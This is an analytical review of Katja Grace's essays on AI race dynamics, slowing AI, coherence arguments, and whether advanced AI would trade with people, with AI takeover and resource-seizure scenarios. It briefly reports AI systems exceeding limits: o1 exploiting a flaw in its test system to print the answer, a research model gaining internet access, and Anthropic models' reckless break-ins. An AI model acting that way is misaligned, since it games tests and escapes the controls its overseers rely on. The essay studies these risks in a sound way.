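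Grace does not calculate where one game turns into another, but it follows from her rules. Let *p* be the chance that building destroys everything. Someone who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player is building anyway, joining in gives −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 from abstaining as long as *p* is below 90%. So building is always the better choice below 45%, never above 90%, and in between only if the other player builds.

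The players also have to guess what the other will do. Suppose the chance of doom is 50% and you think the other player will build with probability *q*. Building gives you −1 − 5*q* on average and abstaining gives −10*q*, so building is better for you if *q* is more than 20%. Both players could prefer that nobody builds, and know this about each other, yet one of them thinking the other is more than 20% likely to build would be enough to start the race. That makes the essay's result much less comforting. Grace's surveys also make it less comforting, because the median AI researcher estimates a 5–10% chance of human extinction, which with these payoffs puts the players in an ordinary arms race.

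But Grace warns that she made the numbers up, and they treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone becomes worse than abstaining at a doom risk of about 8%. At a 50% risk, you would have to be more than 92% sure that the other player was building to justify building too. The upper limit stays at 90%, because abstaining no longer protects you once your rival is building.

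Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how bad it would be to lose. One commenter described a common view in the industry, that AI is less likely to turn against humanity than China is to impose a lasting dictatorship if democracies hold back. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will favor racing at levels of risk where Grace would stop. She considers slowing down the robustly sensible choice, and racing a clever plan that is terrible if its assumptions are wrong. Another reader noted that many people close to the US government would say the reverse, that staying ahead of China is plain good sense and AI doom is the exotic theory.

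Grace's friends made a subtler argument for racing. They said that even if most races end in death, it matters who wins because so much is at stake in the few good outcomes. She built a spreadsheet to test this. In its first model, two players divide their effort between safety and making AI more capable. More work on capabilities improves a player's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and each player benefits from part of the other's safety work.

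In one example from her model, you should go as slowly as possible, even though the conditions sound like an obvious case for racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your opponent is somewhat more likely than you to waste a good outcome, and puts everything into capabilities. If you do the same, you have an even chance of winning. If you put everything into safety, you will certainly lose, but your opponent gets half the benefit of your safety work.

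A rough calculation, not in the essay, shows why. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a player's total safety is the chance that their AI is aligned, and the other 86% of unaligned outcomes go as well as aligned ones. A race with no safety work is then worth about 0.84 on average. If you work only on safety, your opponent wins with an AI that is half as likely to be unaligned, and the result is worth about 0.88. With these numbers, pure safety work beats an all-out race only if the opponent benefits from more than about 18% of it, so racing would be better if the opponent ignored your research.

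Grace doubts that her models are very good, but she uses them to show that the right speed is not obvious. She also points out that mutual restraint is often stable too, so talking to the other side may be better than trying to outrun it. One reader thought it odd to discuss races without the history of the atomic bomb, whose physicists considered whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere and still went ahead.

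### Betrayal, and who "we" are

People who worried about upsetting AI researchers had described asking for caution as "defecting", the game theory term for breaking a cooperative arrangement. Grace thinks this gets the ethics backwards. Researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think their field might, so asking for caution is cooperating with them. They also have no right to endanger everyone else. If safety advocates fear that the labs will retaliate, she argues, they should say so rather than suggest that asking for caution is wrong.

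She also asks who people mean by "we" when they say "we" cannot slow AI down. Even if campaigning against the labs would be a betrayal by the AI safety community, billions of other people have a stake and owe the labs nothing. If only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied, much as Americans would have.

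She also doesn't think that people are hard to persuade. She had discussed AI risk with her therapist, many Uber drivers and a make-up artist who ranted about it at length. She guesses, with little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown. One commenter agreed that persuasion matters but doubted that policymakers or most AI companies were close to being convinced. He argued that if they were, they could also spend tens of billions of dollars on safety research, which would be easier to ask for than getting companies to stop.

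### What a delay would buy

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that if the leading labs held back, someone less careful would destroy the world a year or two later. Grace thinks even a delay that short would be worth a lot. An extra year adds eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part would have to go into useful work. Relations between countries might improve, or public opinion might change quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, and allow a longer delay. She also points out that regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much more than two years.

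Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected a slowdown to make things worse in two ways. While AI developers wait, computers and algorithms keep improving, creating an "overhang" of unused capacity that could make progress very sudden when work resumes. This might make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. Restrictions would also fall mainly on companies that admit they are building something dangerous, and might miss those that say they only make useful tools.

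Grace had considered a similar argument, that faster progress now might be smoother and so safer, and thought it could go either way. Shah's first objection applies more strongly to a ban on large training runs, which would leave the overhang growing, than to a limit on chip production, which would also slow the overhang's growth.

She is more confident that regulators can slow AI down without understanding it. Obstructing something takes less knowledge than making it work, and badly designed rules delay things every day. *We can prevent progress*, a later LessWrong essay, asks whether anyone really thinks the FDA does not slow the pharmaceutical industry. One reader of that essay had no doubt that the US government could tie AI companies up in red tape, but suspected that this would slow safety research at least as much. Crude rules could also obstruct narrow medical AI, which Grace hopes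 might extend people's lives without the need for dangerous AI. So regulators who don't understand AI may still be able to delay it, but the delay helps only if safety research gains on AI in the meantime.

### Reception, and restraint in 2026

The essay has 551 points in LessWrong's archive for the month, compared with 354 for the next post on the list (LessWrong, 2022). It came fourth in the *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, well ahead of "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case". Two of the three posts above it were the Yudkowsky posts that Grace had quoted as examples of pessimism about delay.

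One reviewer, who had read an early draft and hesitated over its strategy, called the essay "among the most important posts of 2022". The reviewer recalled that many people had begun to treat slowing AI as a goal around the time it appeared. But the arguments that caught on were often about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, and would count against many technologies that pose no comparable danger. The reviewer was tempted to ally with people who cared about those issues, but warned that it is hard to be in an alliance without absorbing its beliefs. This is a drawback of something Grace had counted as an advantage, that public opposition can work without much understanding.

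Grace (2023) presented the argument about racing to TIME readers in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*. She explained that one side can pull ahead and win a normal arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

By late 2026 there were some cases of restraint. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without live internet access. So a leading company can stop its most important work for safety reasons, as Grace thought lab leaders could. But the pause lasted only 11 days and followed a specific failure, so it is weak evidence that a company would stop for a year over a danger that had not yet appeared, or that its competitors would stop too.

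*An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a LessWrong post responding to alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for slower progress rather than a complete halt. This proposal is closer to the first item on Grace's list, and a brief pause by any one company cannot test it.

Governments have started to talk as well. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. This counts against the idea that China is impossible to talk to. But guardrails need not slow AI down, and in Grace's 50% game, talking helps only if it leaves each side at least 80% confident that the other will not build. A promise without details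 or any way to check it is unlikely to create that confidence.

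## Three shorter essays: coherence, whose values AI serves, and trade with ants

In 2022, Grace hoped that good information might do much to stop dangerous AI, though two years earlier she had described a buyer who has the information and still wants the product.

### Whose values win?

Grace (2020) argues in *Misalignment and misuse* that the labels people often use to sort AI disasters, which are misuse, misalignment and accident, become less helpful when you think about a specific scenario. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but it happened because of an error.

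In her scenario, companies can buy AI systems that plan business strategy. The systems are profitable, but they accumulate resources and influence over time, and their only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob is deciding whether to get one. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but having one will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He probably doesn't hesitate, just as people who expect climate change to be catastrophic in the distant future still buy petrol vehicles for their businesses. Eventually the AI systems put all the resources in the universe into a host of thriving 21st-century businesses, and the future is worthless.

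All three labels fit. The strange values that win are the AI's, which sounds like misalignment. But Bob chose this knowingly, which sounds like misuse. And legislators or the technology's makers may have left the choice to people like Bob by accident. Grace calls this "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

Grace asks in her title whose values are manifest, meaning whose values the outcome fulfils. She answers that it may make no sense to name one party, because Bob got a great business, the AI got the future, and the bargain needed both of them.

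This makes it easier to see that a disaster can be preventable at several points. If the AI had better values, Bob could have his business without anyone losing the future. If the law stopped him from buying the system, his indifference to the distant future would do no harm. The scenario also shows a limit to Grace's later hope about good information. Bob would not change his mind if he knew more, because the harm would fall on other people.

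But the question doesn't help with disasters that fulfil nobody's values, such as a system releasing a deadly virus through a miscalculation. It also doesn't show which contribution matters most. If a million companies are buying the same product, Bob's refusal has almost no effect, while changing the product's values affects every copy.

The 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's models are a small real example. They were partly an "accident", because the testers made a mistake, and partly "misalignment", because the models acted recklessly.

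### Do inconsistent agents fix themselves?

The coherence argument gives one reason to expect that AI systems with weak or muddled goals will come to pursue them more forcefully. Rohin Shah had objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not necessarily wasted money, because they may have wanted a short trip. So you can't conclude that a system will gather resources or threaten anyone just because it maximises expected utility.

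Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that this argument is about what logic rules out, but people worried about AI need to know what is likely. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more common without making any impossible.

She also argues that behaviour can look consistent when the preferences behind it are not. Her example is Assistant-Bot, which offers to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for a worse membership than you could have had for $5. An observer could say that Assistant-Bot wanted this sequence of purchases. But if it wants you to have a good membership and more money, and weighs those aims differently each time, it has a reason to change.

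Grace admits that it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside a machine. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and their car will probably drive off in the end.

She guesses that agents usually resolve such conflicts by becoming less wasteful versions of themselves. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin. An agent that wastes less also pushes harder towards its goal, as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three who take turns and disagree about everything.

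An example in her 2022 "Counterarguments" essay complicates this. An agent has these preferences about fruit:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

Suppose it tries to remove the inconsistency by valuing oranges the same as pears. If bananas keep their old place above pears, the result is:

apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

The preferences are still circular. A trader could charge the agent a penny for each fruit it prefers to the one it holds, and swap equally good fruit for free. Before the change, an agent holding an apple pays for a pear, pays for an orange, swaps it for a banana and pays to get an apple back. After the change, it pays for a pear, swaps it for an orange, pays for a banana and pays for the apple. It loses three pennies either way. Deciding that apples are better than pears would have broken the circle, but the agent changed its preferences about oranges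 instead.

Grace can therefore say that a force towards coherence exists without knowing how strong it is. An agent that cares about money has some reason to stop losing it for nothing, and that reason is enough to create a force. How much the agent changes depends on whether it notices the loss, how difficult a repair would be and whether the repair works. One reader suggested that an agent might find an easy way to avoid one trap and leave the rest of its preferences alone. The fruit buyer, for example, could stop dealing with that trader.

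Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, so the force towards coherence can't be overwhelming for every kind of mind. Grace doesn't think this settles much about AI, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took people a very long time to evolve. AI Impacts' summary page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), published two weeks later, says only that there appears to be "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, given some initial goal-directedness.

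That condition was Shah's concern. In the LessWrong discussion of *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, he said that Grace had mistaken his target. He accepted that an agent that cares about things has reason to pursue them consistently. He objected to the claim that a superintelligent system must care about things at all, and doubted that GPT-3, for instance, did. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals (having some drive towards something at least some of the time) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Coherence might turn a system's weak goals into strong ones, but it can't give the system weak goals to begin with. Shah agreed, and agreed that the strength of the effect was unclear.

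Part of the dispute was about the word "imply", which many people hear as "make more likely". Rob Bensinger suggested that Shah use "entail" in his title instead, and the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page now lists the post with that word. The missing step Shah pointed out matters less in practice than it did in 2021, because companies now deliberately train models to complete tasks, which gives the models at least weak goals.

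Richard Ngo objected, more basically, that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser. He compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. You could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, but that wouldn't show that real people have them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a health-point system would be very useful if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said the system would be a terrible guide to designing an artificial liver.

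This is a good objection to using theorems about utility to predict the inner workings of an advanced AI. It is a weaker objection to the gym example, because you can see that Assistant-Bot is wasting money without a complete theory of preferences. You might need such a theory to predict what it will be like after a thousand repairs.

### What ants could do for us

In *We don't trade with ants*, published on 10 January 2023, Grace (2023) disputes a common reply to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them. The reply is that we don't trade with ants, because they have nothing we need and, if they did, we could take it. Grace argues that this is mostly wrong, because ants could offer work, which we couldn't get by killing them.

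Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. They could check behind a wall for leaks or smoke, carry glue to a crack in a pipe, sniff out explosives, or dig a tunnel under your garden so you could lay a pipe without digging up the lawn. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. Ants could also leave our houses, so we wouldn't have to kill them.

Grace then estimates the ants' wages. If an ant eats 2 mg of food a day, a colony of a million needs 2 kg, which costs about $3 in sugar. She allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg carcass in perhaps three weeks, or about 70 g a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 g of crumbs. So $5 a day might keep its floor clean. The same money would buy less than nine minutes of a human cleaner's time at $35 an hour. These rough figures probably underestimate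 the ants, because a colony that eats 2 kg a day must be able to gather much more than 70 g.

She concludes that we don't make such deals because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. But AI systems can talk to us. An AI might have many ideas that we could never understand, but a useful bargain can be very simple. For example, "go over there and we won't kill you" would help both us and the ants.

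Grace doesn't conclude that we are safe. She expects that AI systems will eventually be able to do everything people do, and that people will then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. But this might not happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, and people might keep some niche uses for a while.

One reader thought that people could use such a period to trade what AI systems still need for a promise of a small share of the future. But people would have to be able to tell a real promise from a lie, and if they could do that, they might be able to build safe AI anyway. An EA Forum reader worried that an AI with overwhelming force might consider it trade to give people just enough food to keep them working while leaving them no other way to live. Communication doesn't prevent this and may make it easier, because a threat only works on someone who understands it.

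The results of the 2023 LessWrong Review list the essay at number 40. The list starts at zero, so it came 41st.

### Would trade pay enough to live on?

Many hopes about trading with AI rest on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Here is an invented example, which none of these writers uses:

| | Reports per day | or inspections per day | Reports given up per inspection |
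|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| Improved AI system | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The first AI system is better than the person at both jobs. But in the time each takes to inspect a building, the AI could write five reports, while the person could write only half of one. Suppose they agree to trade two reports for each inspection. The person inspects two buildings in the time they would need to write one report, and receives four. The AI gives up four reports but saves enough time to write ten, so it gains six.

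Then the AI gets better at inspections. The person still has a comparative advantage in them, but the AI will now trade at most one report for each inspection, so the person can earn no more than two reports a day. If food and rent cost as much as three reports a day, the person can't live on the work. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* makes the same point, that comparative advantage determines who should do which job but not what anyone gets paid. People still keep horses, but Europe has about 90% fewer than in 1890.

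In the example, the cost of replacing the person with an AI limits their pay. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for a whole economy, where wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Such wages could be good if computing power stays scarce. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (May 2026) argues that it will, partly because transistors can shrink by a factor of only about 140 before they reach the width of an atom. Yet by its own figures, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Transistors shrank far less than that over the same period, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, and the atomic limit may not prevent further savings.

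Wages could also fall a long way without anyone losing their job. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI firms enter the market and all fourteen human workers stay employed, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that if AI workers multiply faster than factories and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less and less, and pay falls for everyone, possibly below subsistence. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Barnett put the chance of wages falling that low at about 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century.

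Maxwell Tabarrok is more hopeful in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (January 2025). He thinks people differ enough from AI systems to specialise and trade with them, and so will probably avoid the fate of horses. But he agrees that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough to eat, and calls his case plausible and supported by history, not a mathematical deduction. At the other extreme, *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model in which much more powerful agents bring weaker ones no economic benefit. Both sides gain in the textbook case, so this result must depend on assumptions the textbook doesn't make.

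### Would trade keep us safe?

In the example above, the AI gains six reports a day by trading. Suppose the land and electricity that keep the person alive could instead run the AI for an extra tenth of a day. That would be worth ten reports, so the AI would gain more by taking the land and electricity than by trading.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about sunlight in September 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who say that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would lose about one part in two billion of its light by leaving a gap for Earth. For the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, the same share would be $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. He won't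 buy a biscuit from you for $77 either, because he can get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, AI systems would trade sunlight to people only if people used it to make something the AI systems valued more than what they could make with the same light.

Yudkowsky is right that a large solar system gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare us. But sparing us would take so little that an AI that cared about people even slightly would probably do it. He accepts this, but thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care about people.

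His argument also requires at least one AI to want nearly all the sunlight. He expects this because companies keep training for persistence, and he cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the software and had it print the answer. This shows great persistence at an assigned task, but that is very different from wanting as much energy as possible forever. A weak pseudo-agent might be persistent in the situations it trained for and do little outside them.

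A reply a few days later, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, points out that the economist David Ricardo's original theory compares trading with being left alone. The theory says that both countries do better by trading, so it assumes that each can choose not to, which horses never could. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with you if you already have protection against theft, but can't provide that protection.

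The argument came up again in late 2025, after Seb Krier of Google DeepMind made an online tool showing how ten people and ten AIs might divide work. Simon Lermen objected in *Comparative Advantage and AI* that companies can keep adding AIs, which may eventually buy up the land and other resources that people need. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* replied that Lermen was attacking a view nobody held, and Krier had said that comparative advantage alone would not make things go well.

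Grace's essay lists jobs for ants. A critic called it "unusually weak", arguing that ants could never understand a request to spy on a submarine yard, and that people might be just as unable to follow a superintelligence's orders. The critic added that we can't build good ant-sized robots, whereas a superintelligence could build something better than a human. The point about orders seems wrong for many jobs, since people often do useful work without understanding the whole plan. The point about robots is harder to answer, since Grace's ants are worth hiring because we have no good substitute for them.

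*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) examines when an AI that cares nothing for people would still choose to trade with them. In the paper's simplest model, the AI wants zinc that people own. It does best by stealing unpunished, less well by trading, and worst by stealing and being punished, so it will trade if people can make a believable threat to punish it. With the numbers used earlier, if trading is worth six to the AI, stealing unpunished is worth ten, and stealing and being punished is worth minus ten, it will trade whenever it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%.

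Thompson then takes away people's protections one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, it will limit its theft so that they don't leave. If they can't leave either, a patient AI will still take only part of what they make, because ruining them would leave less to take later. People can also threaten to produce only enough to survive, and the AI may then have to pay in advance for anything more. In his model, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape, and that cares little about the future.

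This develops Grace's point that you can't steal work that nobody has done yet. But it also depends on the AI wanting what people produce. If machines could use the same land and energy to produce more, a patient AI would have more reason to replace people, and they would gain very little by threatening to stop working.
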